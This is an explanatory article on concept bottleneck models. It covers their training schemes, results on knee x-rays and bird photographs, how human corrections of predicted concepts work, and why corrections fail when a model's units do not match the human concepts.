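# Concept bottleneck models: human-labelled concepts and when correcting them helps

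## What a concept bottleneck model is and how it is trained

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. It first predicts properties of the input that people have named and labelled, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray or "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird. It then uses those properties to predict the answer, such as a disease grade or a species. The properties are called concepts, and they form a bottleneck because the second step receives no other information. CBMs belong to interpretability research, the part of machine learning that tries to help people understand how models work. Much of their appeal is that a person can overwrite a wrongly predicted concept and get a new answer.

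*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. It opens with the example of a radiologist who grades knee osteoarthritis with the help of a model. She might want to know whether the model detected a narrowed gap between the bones, or whether its grade would change if she told it that the x-ray showed a bone spur. An ordinary image classifier gives her no way to ask either question. Engineers train such a network end to end, adjusting all its parameters together so that it predicts the right grade from the pixels. This training doesn't assign "bone spur" to any particular part of the network. The network may well contain information about bone spurs, but spread over many units and mixed with other information.

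### The two parts of the model

Let x be the input (the pixels of the x-ray), y the correct answer (the grade) and c the list of k concept values that people have assigned to that x-ray. Each training example is a triple (x, c, y). The first part of a CBM, the concept encoder g, maps the input to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second part, the label predictor f, maps the predicted concepts to a predicted answer, ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

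In the knee model of Koh and colleagues, x is an image of 512 by 512 pixels and k is 10. The encoder reduces some 262,000 pixel values to ten numbers, and the label predictor receives only those ten. The grade therefore depends on the x-ray only through the predicted concepts, so two x-rays with the same ten predicted values get the same grade, however different they look.

The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the answer. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this as y ⊥ x | c in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of the field. Real concept lists often don't meet this assumption. The concepts don't have to cause the answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. A model can still use swelling to predict the grade.

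Koh and colleagues built a CBM from an existing image network by resizing one of its layers to have k units, one for each concept, and adding a term to the training objective that pushes each unit towards its own concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) compares this arrangement with the "localist" representations of early neural-network research. People have to supply concept labels for the training data, but the trained model needs only the image.

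A CBM's concept accuracy is how often its predicted concepts are right, and its task accuracy is how often its final answer is right.

Researchers could also connect an ordinary network with human concepts by training it first and then fitting a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's internal activations. But even a good probe doesn't show how to change the network's internal state for that concept alone. Another option was to train a network to predict both the concepts and the answer from shared layers. Such a network doesn't use its concept outputs to compute the answer, so changing one of them has no effect on the answer.

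### Forerunners

The idea behind CBMs is older than the name. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on arranging concepts into hierarchies, places them in a line of attribute-based methods dating back to two 2009 papers.

Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for traits that people can describe, such as age, hair colour and eyeglasses. These turned each photograph into a list of 65 scores, and a final classifier compared the two lists. This cut the error rate on the then-standard benchmark by about 24% relative to the best earlier method. The labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and were kept only if three workers agreed. The team gathered more than 125,000 such labels in a month for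 less than $5,000.

*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which there were no training pictures. The dataset covered 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. A system that has learned to detect stripes and hooves from pictures of other animals can recognise a zebra from a description that mentions those attributes.

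End-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than these systems, and many researchers concluded that reasoning through concepts reduced accuracy. They kept using bottlenecks mostly where training examples were scarce, then returned to them in the late 2010s for particular tasks such as diagnosing retinal disease. Koh and colleagues tested whether bottlenecks make modern networks less accurate.

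### Three ways to train it

Training uses two loss functions. L_Y(ŷ, y) measures how far the predicted answer is from the correct one, and L_C(ĉ, c) measures how far the predicted concepts are from the correct ones, summed over all k concepts. Every Σ below runs over the training examples.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, and f learns from the true, human-supplied concepts:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

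Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and trains f on what g actually produces:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g together minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ]

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes a concept error relative to an error in the answer. The smaller λ is, the more the encoder can depart from the human labels wherever that improves the answer. Koh and colleagues note that the joint model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network as λ goes to zero, and approaches the sequential model as λ grows without limit.

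An independently trained label predictor f is trained only on correct concept values, but in use it receives the encoder's predictions, errors included. A sequentially trained f learns from those predictions, so it can put less weight on the bone spur unit if the encoder predicts bone spurs poorly. Joint training also lets the concepts shift to suit the task, which helps accuracy but risks changing what they mean.

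For each yes-or-no concept, the encoder computes an unbounded score, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability between 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues fed f the raw scores in their sequential and joint classifiers. When they fed a joint bird model the probabilities instead, its error on species rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspected that the sigmoid made the network harder to train.

No single training scheme has become standard. Joint and sequential training are both common in the survey by Knab and colleagues. Independent training is attractive for anyone who wants to correct concepts, but it needs human concept labels for both halves of the model.

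### The knee x-rays and the birds

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two datasets that later work has kept returning to.

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running study of knee osteoarthritis that enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, according to NYU's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* catalogue entry. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 of these people, with each data point covering one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity. The grade normally runs from 0 to 4, but Koh and colleagues merged the lowest two grades, which the available concept labels barely distinguished, giving a scale from 0 to 3.

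Radiologists had also assessed 18 more specific findings. Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, because they had too few positive cases to learn from and including them made the grades worse. The remaining ten describe bone spurs at four places in the knee, hardening of the bone at four, and narrowing of the joint space on its two sides. They are ordinal, so each records a degree of severity rather than a yes or no.

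The bird photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took their list of attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The list has 28 groups, such as belly colour, which split into 312 yes-or-no attributes. Mechanical Turk workers labelled every photograph with these attributes. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels by majority vote, then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

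The task was hard in 2011, when Wah and colleagues identified the species correctly 10.3% of the time from whole photographs, and 17.3% of the time when they supplied the true positions of the bird's parts. By 2020 an ordinary network was more than 80% accurate. That figure may be partly inflated, since Caltech warns that CUB's test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which researchers commonly pretrain their networks. Koh and colleagues started all their models from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so any overlap should affect comparisons between those models less.

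### What the bottleneck cost in 2020

The table gives the errors that Koh and colleagues measured on held-out test data. For OAI, the task error is a root mean square error in grades, and the concept error is in standard deviations of each concept. For CUB, both errors are the share of wrong predictions. The standard model has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from a probe.

| Model | OAI task error | CUB task error | OAI concept error | CUB concept error |
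|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |

On the x-rays, the joint and sequential bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard model, and the difference was larger than the variation between training runs. The independent model's results varied too much between runs to tell whether it did better or worse than the standard model.

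The results on bird photographs are less favourable to bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues describe these models as comparable to standard ones overall, which seems fair for the joint model, since it made only 2.4 more mistakes per hundred photographs. The description is too generous to the independent model, which made over a third more mistakes than the standard network. Joint training closed most of that gap, but it also allows the model's concepts to drift from the human labels.

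The joint results depend on λ, which Koh and colleagues set to 1 for OAI and 0.01 for CUB. In each case they chose the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. The concept losses are summed, so the weight of the whole concept term also depends on the number of concepts. For CUB, which has 112, the term is about 1.1 times the average concept loss, compared with 10 times for the OAI x-rays.

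Koh and colleagues report that the average CUB attribute is present about once for every nine times it is absent, so a model that always answered "absent" would have a low concept error. The F1 score avoids this problem by measuring only how well a model finds the attributes that are present. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probe, so training on the concepts clearly helped the models predict them.

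Why would a bottleneck ever help accuracy? Koh and colleagues sketch an answer for a simple case in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the answer is a noisy linear function of the concepts. They compare the excess error of the two approaches, meaning the error beyond what the best possible model would make, as the amount of training data grows without limit:

excess error with an independent bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

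Here d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answer and in the concepts. When k is much smaller than d, as with ten concepts and a large image, the bound is about one half if the concepts are as noisy as the answer, and about one eleventh if their noise has a tenth of the variance. Concepts with little noise therefore provide useful extra supervision. A deep network applied to x-rays is far from a linear model, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it is consistent with another result. On OAI, a sequential CBM trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard model trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues found no such large saving in data on CUB.

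Koh and colleagues also tested the models with misleading backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one kind of place in training and shuffling the places at test time. The standard model got 62.7% of the species wrong, while the joint and independent CBMs each got 48.2% wrong. An attribute such as black wings occurs in many species and so appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor predictor of it. The CBMs were still not very robust, with nearly half their answers wrong, and Koh and colleagues did not expect every set of concepts to give this protection.

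### How the field has grown

Knab and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on CBMs: two each from 2020 and 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers use only images, and the label predictor is usually a single linear layer, whose weights a person can read. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers published since 2020 and found CUB in 72 papers and OAI in only six.

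*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still lists the loss of accuracy among the field's basic problems. It compares concept bottleneck models with a simple linear classifier on top of the same pretrained image network, and the linear classifier is often more accurate.

Knab and colleagues sort the many variants by dividing a CBM into four modules: input, concepts, output and training. Their most useful distinction is within the concept module, between concept semantics, which is choosing the concepts and defining what they mean, and concept grounding, which is detecting them in data. For the knee model, semantics means deciding that "bone spur" belongs on the list and what counts as one, and grounding means linking the term to patterns of pixels. A designer can define a concept well but ground it badly. Knab and colleagues mention a model that might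 detect "outdoors" from the presence of grass.

Designers can choose the concepts first and then train a model to detect them (top-down), or let an algorithm find recurring patterns and name them afterwards (bottom-up). The models of 2020 were top-down. Experts or an identification guide supplied the list of concepts, and the encoder was trained on human labels. Many newer systems use pretrained language and vision models for one or both of these jobs, largely because concept labels are expensive. With human labels, grounding depends on the concept loss L_C, which compares a unit's output with its named concept only on the examples that people have labelled.

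## How a person changes a prediction by correcting a concept

Suppose a radiologist compares an x-ray with the concepts a CBM predicted from it and notices a bone spur the model missed. She can correct that concept's value, and the model will recompute the grade. This correction, called an intervention, doesn't change the model's parameters, so it needs no retraining and has no effect on the next x-ray.

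### One correction, step by step

An invented knee model with two concepts is enough to show the arithmetic. Each concept runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the label predictor f is linear:

ŷ = 0.2 + 1.5 × spur + 1.1 × narrow

For one x-ray, the encoder g predicts 0.2 for the bone spur and 0.9 for the narrowed joint space, so the predicted grade is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.99 = 1.49. The radiologist agrees about the narrowing but sees a clear spur, so she changes the spur value from 0.2 to 1. Then f runs again and gives a grade of 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.99 = 2.69. The encoder does not run again, and the narrowing value stays at 0.9.

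*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives a general notation for this. The person picks a set S of concepts to correct. The corrected list c̃ contains the true value c_j for every concept in S and the predicted value ĉ_j for all the others, and the new answer is f(c̃). If f is linear with weight w_j on concept j, correcting that concept changes the answer by w_j(c_j − ĉ_j), which in the example is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A correction therefore has a large effect only if the predicted value was far off and the concept has a large weight. If f is not linear, the effect also depends on the values of the other concepts.

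The real knee model of Koh and colleagues works the same way, but its concepts are severity scores on a standardised scale. The radiologist's score is converted to that scale and entered directly into the list.

A person could also try to change the model's answer by editing the image. For example, if the model fails to detect the dots on a skin lesion, a user could digitally enhance them until it does. Skirzyński and colleagues call this manipulation, and call correcting the predicted concept confirmation. Manipulation depends on the encoder responding as intended, while confirmation bypasses the encoder.

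Overwriting a concept also lets a person test what-if questions. If changing "narrow" to 0 turns a severe grade into a mild one, the narrowing made the predicted grade severe. This result describes the model rather than the patient because, as Koh and colleagues stress, an intervention changes a value inside the model and nothing in the real world. Entering swelling that the model failed to detect can therefore make the predicted grade more accurate, even though swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

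### Why yes-or-no concepts are harder to correct

On the knee x-rays, f expects a severity score and the radiologist supplies one. The bird model is more awkward. A person can say whether the wing is black, but in the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, f reads the encoder's raw score for that attribute, called a logit. Inverting the sigmoid function gives the logit ℓ for any probability p:

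p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), so ℓ = log(p / (1 − p))

A definite yes means p = 1, which has an infinite logit, and a definite no gives minus infinity. A probability slightly short of certainty gives a finite logit, but the person's answer doesn't determine which probability to use. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a logit of 2.9, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.999 to 6.9. A linear f multiplies the logit by a weight, so a "yes" entered as 0.999 counts for more than twice as much as a "yes" entered as 0.95.

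Koh and colleagues corrected a concept by replacing its logit with a percentile of the logits that the encoder produced for that concept over the training set. They used the 95th percentile for a yes and the 5th percentile for a no, a choice they described as ad hoc.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that this procedure breaks Bayes' rule. A person who reports a black wing supplies the concept, and the model then needs a logit that is typical of birds with black wings. The sigmoid answers the reverse question, namely how probable a black wing is given a certain logit. Bayes' rule connects the two:

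p(ℓ | c = 1) = P(c = 1 | ℓ) × p(ℓ) / P(c = 1)

Inverting the sigmoid ignores the term p(ℓ), which describes how common each logit is. A very high logit may indicate that a black wing is almost certain, yet be rare even among birds with black wings. The percentile rule uses the distribution of logits, but only two points of it. Those points are sensible choices if the distribution has two separate peaks, one for birds with the attribute and one for birds without it, and if the percentiles fall near the peaks. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition.

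Almudévar and colleagues also argue that the units are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities do not match how often they are right. They attribute this to training each unit to separate one attribute value, such as a black wing, from all the rest. A logit that converts to 0.95 may then not correspond to a 95% chance of a black wing. In their experiments, correcting several concepts in an ordinary CBM could increase the error. They propose training each unit towards a fixed target value for each possible answer, so that a person correcting a concept has a definite number to enter.

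The rule can also move a logit in the wrong direction when the model's concept prediction was already correct. The average CUB attribute is present in about one photograph in ten. If the encoder ranks the photographs well, those with the attribute have the top tenth of the logits, and the 95th percentile falls in the middle of them. Confirming a correct "yes" would then lower the logit in about half of the photographs that have the attribute. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) raised this problem for a model that passes each correction on to related concepts, where a shift in the wrong direction would spread. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) points out that percentile edits can also worsen a plain CBM's prediction, even when the person's label matches the model's.

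It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) used CUB to compare several rules for choosing the value to write in for a corrected concept. They scored each rule by its average accuracy over the course of the corrections, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a plain CBM corrected in random order, writing in 0 or 1 and writing in the percentiles both scored 0.893, while fixed probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 scored 0.885. But the label predictor in that CBM takes as input zeros and ones sampled from the concept probabilities, so the comparison doesn't test the models that use logits, which the objections are mainly about. In one model that passes corrections on to related concepts, the percentile rule scored far lower than near-certain values (0.780 against 0.885). Hoffmann and colleagues found no rule that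 was best everywhere.

A designer can avoid the problem by giving f inputs that a person can supply. An independently trained f learns from the true concept labels, which are zeros and ones, so a person's yes can be entered as a 1. In the joint bird models, corrections also worked better when f took probabilities as input than when it took logits, although the logit version was more accurate. Koh and colleagues left open how to combine that accuracy with the better response to corrections.

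Rounding each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f involves a similar compromise. Shin and colleagues found that rounding tends to raise the initial error, but that the gap shrinks as corrections accumulate. Shen and colleagues replaced a linear f with a set of small decision trees that take binary concepts as input. Before any corrections, the trees got 75.9% of species right, against 79.8% for the linear f, but they overtook it after three rounds of correction, each covering up to three concepts. Shen and colleagues partly credit the binary values for this, but the trees also determined which concepts the person should correct, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the values.

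### Groups of attributes and hidden body parts

Many of the 112 bird attributes are different answers to the same question, such as "wing is red" and "wing is black", but each has its own unit. Koh and colleagues therefore grouped attributes whose names begin the same way and corrected each group as a whole. They assumed that a person would name the wing colour once, and that this would set every wing-colour unit.

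This produces 28 groups with an average of four attributes each, so "five corrections" may mean five attributes or about twenty. Shin and colleagues corrected attributes on CUB both ways, in random order. Halving the error took 43 single attributes or 11 groups, a little under 40% of the total in each case. In general, they found that correcting whole groups helps less than correcting the same number of attributes spread across different groups, presumably because attributes within a group give overlapping information.

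Hidden body parts also complicate the simulation. All birds of a species share the same labels, so a tern photographed with its wings out of view still has a label for wing colour, which no one could supply by looking at the photograph. CUB records which parts are visible in each image, and Koh and colleagues used this to keep the simulation realistic. According to the main text of their paper, they replaced a concept only if it was visible, but according to the appendix, they set the corrected value to 0 if the concept was not visible.

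Those two rules have very different effects. Writing 0 for "black wing" gives f the input for a wing that is not black, when the person knows only that she can't see the wing. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error on species rose with each intervention, to more than seven times its starting value. For a Black Tern with hidden wings, the encoder had correctly inferred black wings from the rest of the picture, and the intervention replaced that prediction with 0. Shin and colleagues recommend not intervening on concepts that aren't visible.

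### What simulated corrections achieved

Koh and colleagues simulated a person making corrections by looking up the true concept values in the test data, rather than recruiting radiologists or birdwatchers. For each test example, they replaced one predicted concept or group of concepts with its label, ran f again, replaced another, and so on. Plotting the average error or accuracy against the number of corrections gives an intervention curve. This is still a common way to evaluate CBMs. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses it on CUB, correcting groups in random order.

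The left end of an intervention curve shows the model's ordinary performance. The right end shows how well f works when every concept has its true value, since the prediction is then f(c) and doesn't depend on the encoder. The start of the curve matters most to a busy radiologist because it shows how much she gains from one or two corrections.

On the knee x-rays, correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. With those two corrections, the CBM had a much lower error than the standard model, which a person can't correct. Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data.

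How much correction helped depended on the training method. Before any correction, the independent model was slightly the worst of the three bottleneck models, but it was the best once all ten concepts had their true values. This is expected, because its f learned from true concept values, and each correction brings its input closer to them. In the sequential and joint models, true values can differ from the inputs f was trained on. A joint model trained with too little weight on the concept labels became slightly worse when corrected.

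The form of the label predictor f also mattered, though Koh and colleagues could not explain why. When they replaced the small neural network that served as f in their knee model with a single linear layer, the model was about as accurate without corrections but gained less from them. Unfamiliar inputs can't fully explain this, because it also happened with independent training. The grade may depend on combinations of findings that a linear formula can't express, and errors in the predicted concepts might hide that weakness until someone corrects them. Two models with the same concept accuracy and the same task accuracy can therefore respond quite differently to the same correction.

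Accuracy on the bird photographs improved more slowly, and a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues chose the groups at random and suspected that many of the queries were irrelevant. The concept error rate supports this. The independent model gets 3.4% of the 112 attributes wrong, or about four per photograph, so a randomly chosen attribute rarely needs correcting. But Shin and colleagues found that even a single wrong concept increased the error on species by 25%.

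The independently trained model again gained the most from corrections. Corrections improved every model except the joint model that reads logits, which had been the most accurate bottleneck model on the birds before any correction. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was part of the reason, so they built the version that reads probabilities.

Improvement over a model's own starting point can flatter a model that starts badly. The independent bird model starts well behind the standard network, so its first corrections only make up lost ground. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore also measure gain against an ordinary network:

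gain = accuracy of the CBM after corrections − accuracy of the ordinary network

Researchers often summarise an intervention curve by the area under it, as Hoffmann and colleagues did to compare rules. This score gives the hundredth correction as much weight as the first, although Hoffmann and colleagues expect users to make only a few corrections. In their results, one model had a slightly larger area than another (0.968 against 0.967) but lagged behind it over the first few corrections.

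### The person in these experiments is never wrong

A simulated person who looks up the labels never misreads an x-ray or hesitates between "red" and "reddish-brown", and always agrees with the labels that the model learned from. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason. They were more hopeful about the x-rays, where one radiologist provided most of the concept labels and two read the overall grade. They took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could show it.

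The oracle also has an advantage on the birds because its labels describe the species, not the individual photograph, so supplying enough of them comes close to supplying the answer. In experiments by Shin and colleagues, correcting every concept left an error of 0% on CUB and about 29% on SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease images labelled by experts.

For some photographs, the oracle's answer differs from what a person would see. Most Black Terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones, and the majority vote labels them all black. Shin and colleagues found that correcting this concept helps with the white-bellied birds only if the person enters black. A person who enters white, as the photograph shows, can make a correct prediction wrong.

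## Why a correction fails when the model's concept is not the human one

A radiologist can enter a perfectly accurate value and still make the grade worse. This happens when the unit labelled "bone spur" tracks something other than bone spurs, so that her entry gives the label predictor f false information about that other thing. Koh and colleagues recognised this from the start and made the validity of interventions depend on how well the predicted concepts align with the true ones. The argument has three premises:

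1. A person who corrects a concept enters the value that is true in the human sense of the concept's name.
2. The label predictor f receives a number and no name. It computes the answer from that number using the pattern it learned in training, when the unit's values went with some property of the input.
3. If that property differs from the named concept, a value that is true of the concept can be false of the property, and f then works from false information.

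Corrections therefore reliably improve the answer only if the named concept is the same, or nearly the same, as the property f learned to use.

### Two swapped units

Suppose the severity of a knee is y = 2a + b, where a is 1 if there is a bone spur and b is 1 if the joint space is narrowed. Each finding is present in half of all knees, independently of the other. An invented network detects both findings perfectly but has its units the wrong way round. The unit named "spur" outputs b, the unit named "narrowing" outputs a, and f has learned weights to match:

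ŷ = (spur unit) + 2 × (narrowing unit) = b + 2a

Left alone, this model never makes a mistake. Training on grades alone could easily produce it, because the swapped and unswapped arrangements both have a loss of zero. The trouble starts when a radiologist enters true values:

| Spur a, narrowing b | True grade | No correction | "Spur" set to a | "Narrowing" set to b | Both set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
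| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Even though the radiologist's labels are correct, setting the "spur" unit to a changes the prediction to a + 2a, or 3a, which is off by one grade in half of the knees. Setting only the "narrowing" unit to b gives 3b, which is off by two grades in the same knees. That mean squared error of 2 is worse than the 1.25 of a model that ignores the x-ray and always answers 1.5. Correcting both concepts still leaves errors, because f then computes a + 2b.

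False information can also help by luck. Suppose a knee has both findings and the encoder misses the narrowing. The "spur" unit, which really tracks narrowing, holds 0, and the grade comes out as 2. The radiologist sees the spur, enters 1 and gets the correct grade of 3 for the wrong reason. Because of such cases, the argument concludes only that these corrections don't reliably improve the grade.

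A check of concept accuracy would reveal this swap, since each unit agrees with its label in only half of the knees. But this depends on the two findings being independent. If they differ in only 5% of knees, each swapped unit is 95% accurate even though it tracks the wrong finding. The three errors in the table shrink to 0.05, 0.2 and 0.05, so the corrections still do harm, but only in the rare knees where the findings differ. Koh and colleagues, who use concept accuracy to estimate alignment, similarly warn that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still score well on a skewed validation set.

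### Evidence from trained models

Koh and colleagues built a control to see what happens when a joint knee model is trained with little weight on the concepts. They set λ to 0.01, compared with 1 in their main joint model. The control's units were less well aligned with the radiologists' labels, and correcting them made the model slightly worse.

The argument predicts this result, but the control doesn't isolate meaning as the cause. A joint model's f learns from the encoder's outputs, and true values may lie outside the range it was trained on. A unit could track bone spurs accurately but on an unusual scale, and replacing its value with a radiologist's score could then fail.

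Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model computes one list of concept values from the image and another from the name of each class, then picks the class whose list best matches the image's. For every test image, they raised the units assigned to the concepts labelled as present. They then shuffled which unit was assigned to which label and repeated the test, raising the same number of units per image but the wrong ones. On CUB, matched edits raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%, while shuffled edits lowered it to 53.5%. On ImageNet, matched edits raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, while shuffled edits lowered it only slightly, to 81.1%.

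The gains from matching edits may be inflated. An object detector supplied the concept labels, and in training it searched each image only for concepts listed for that image's class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, the edits also carried information about the correct class. That can't explain why shuffled edits caused a 23-point drop on the birds, though. Matching and shuffled edits were the same size and changed the same number of units, so the difference comes from which units were edited.

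A mismatch does more harm in a model that depends heavily on its concept units. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares several kinds of CBM and finds that correct edits help more, and incorrect edits hurt more, when a model's answers respond more strongly to the concept values. This is an association across a few model types, but it is consistent with the swapped-units example, where the larger weight produced the larger error.

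A mismatched unit can also make a correction useless rather than harmful. Skirzyński and colleagues found this in a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept by a list of numbers called an embedding. To correct a concept, a person replaces the embedding computed from the image with a learned one for "present" or "absent". Training fits these two embeddings to the model's concept detector. If the detector can't recognise a concept, the two end up nearly identical, so f receives almost the same input whichever answer the person gives.

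A model can have any of these failures and still score well on its task, so a user who checks only its answers may miss them. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested CBMs on whether they could tell if a computer-generated picture of objects contained a red pill. A CBM trained on the true concept labels scored 0.99 out of 1 on both the task and its concepts. Another, trained on concept labels from a pretrained vision-language model, scored 0.96 on the task but 0.31 on its concepts.

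Training a knee model on grades alone doesn't seem to make it represent the human concepts in a form that a radiologist could easily find and correct. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to their standard model, and the probes recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models predicted them, with an average correlation with the radiologists' scores of 0.72 instead of 0.84. Probes did about as badly on a self-explaining neural network, a design that encourages an interpretable internal representation without naming any concepts in advance. These results don't prove that the concepts were absent, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

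### A formal definition of alignment

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define alignment through a thought experiment about naming. A radiologist has a knob for each concept she knows, and turning a knob changes only the matching property of the knee in the x-ray. She turns the spur knob and watches the model's units. If she can tell which unit responds and how, she can name that unit "spur". Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer.

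In the notation used here, c_i is the value of human concept i and ĉ_j is the output of unit j. The units are aligned with the concepts if each of them can be written as

ĉ_j = μ_j(c_π(j), N_j)

where π(j) picks out the one concept that unit j tracks, N_j is independent random noise, and μ_j is a function that turns the concept's value into the unit's output. Every concept must have at least one unit, and two conditions must hold:

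- **D1:** as long as concept π(j) stays fixed, unit j stays unchanged, even if someone forcibly changes everything else in the image.
- **D2:** averaged over the noise, the output of unit j either always rises or always falls as the value of concept π(j) rises.

A unit that responds to both spurs and narrowing fails D1. So does a unit with leakage, meaning it carries information beyond its concept's human label. A unit whose value rises from no spur to a mild spur and then falls for a severe one fails D2, because the radiologist couldn't tell from the value how bad the spur is. Marconato and colleagues also extend the definition to blocks of units, which suits concepts such as wing colour that take up several units.

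Corrections require more than this definition guarantees. The swapped knee model satisfies it, with π sending the "spur" unit to narrowing and the "narrowing" unit to spurs. A unit that outputs 1 for a healthy knee and 0 for a spur also satisfies it. Both are harmless in the thought experiment because the radiologist names the units after watching them. In a CBM, the units are already named, so she also needs each unit to have the name of the concept it tracks, and she needs to know which number to enter for each value. The difficulty with logits is that she doesn't know which number to enter, which can spoil a correction even when the unit tracks the right concept.

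Swapped units are easy to repair, since exchanging the two names fixes the model without retraining. But someone has to discover the swap first, and correct answers won't reveal it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recognises even digits and has units with Latin names. When shown a zero, it turns on the unit named "unum" (one), leaves the unit named "nulla" (zero) off, and still correctly answers that the digit is even. The data and the model's answers allow more than one translation between the units and human concepts, so choosing the right one requires further information, such as examples with labelled concepts.

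The amount of further information needed depends on how much the units mix the concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider ℓ yes-or-no concepts that can vary independently. If the units are aligned, as they define the term, changing each concept once is enough to find its unit, which takes about ℓ examples. If the units combine the concepts in an arbitrary reversible way, it may take up to 2^ℓ examples. For ten concepts, that is about 10 examples in the first case and up to 1,024 in the second.

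### A correctable network with no concept loss

One experiment seems to contradict this argument. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained an image network on CUB without any concept loss, so training never penalised a unit for disagreeing with a concept label. Writing in true concept values still made the network's species predictions more accurate.

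Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 of the 28 groups of bird attributes, chosen at random, which left 22 attributes. Each was assigned to one neuron in the network's second-to-last layer, while the other neurons in that layer remained free to carry anything useful. Training then added an intervention loss to the ordinary loss on the species:

L_int = Σ L_Y(f(g(x) with all labelled concepts set to c), y)

Each training photograph passes through f twice. In the first pass, f receives the network's own activations. In the second, the attribute labels, as zeros and ones, replace the activations of the 22 chosen neurons. Training penalises wrong species predictions in both passes, and a weight sets how much the second penalty counts.

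The 22 neurons also came to track their attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga measured this with the ROC-AUC, the probability that a neuron gives a higher value to a random photograph with the attribute than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 50%, and the network averaged 80.79%. An independently trained CBM, whose encoder learns directly from the concept labels, averaged 93.90% on the same task.

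The experiment shows that alignment doesn't require a concept loss. But training still used human labels. They were inputs to f, whereas a concept loss would have used them as targets for g. In the second pass, f learned which species go with a human label of 1 for "black wing". A person who later enters a 1 is therefore using the code that f was trained on, as the argument requires.

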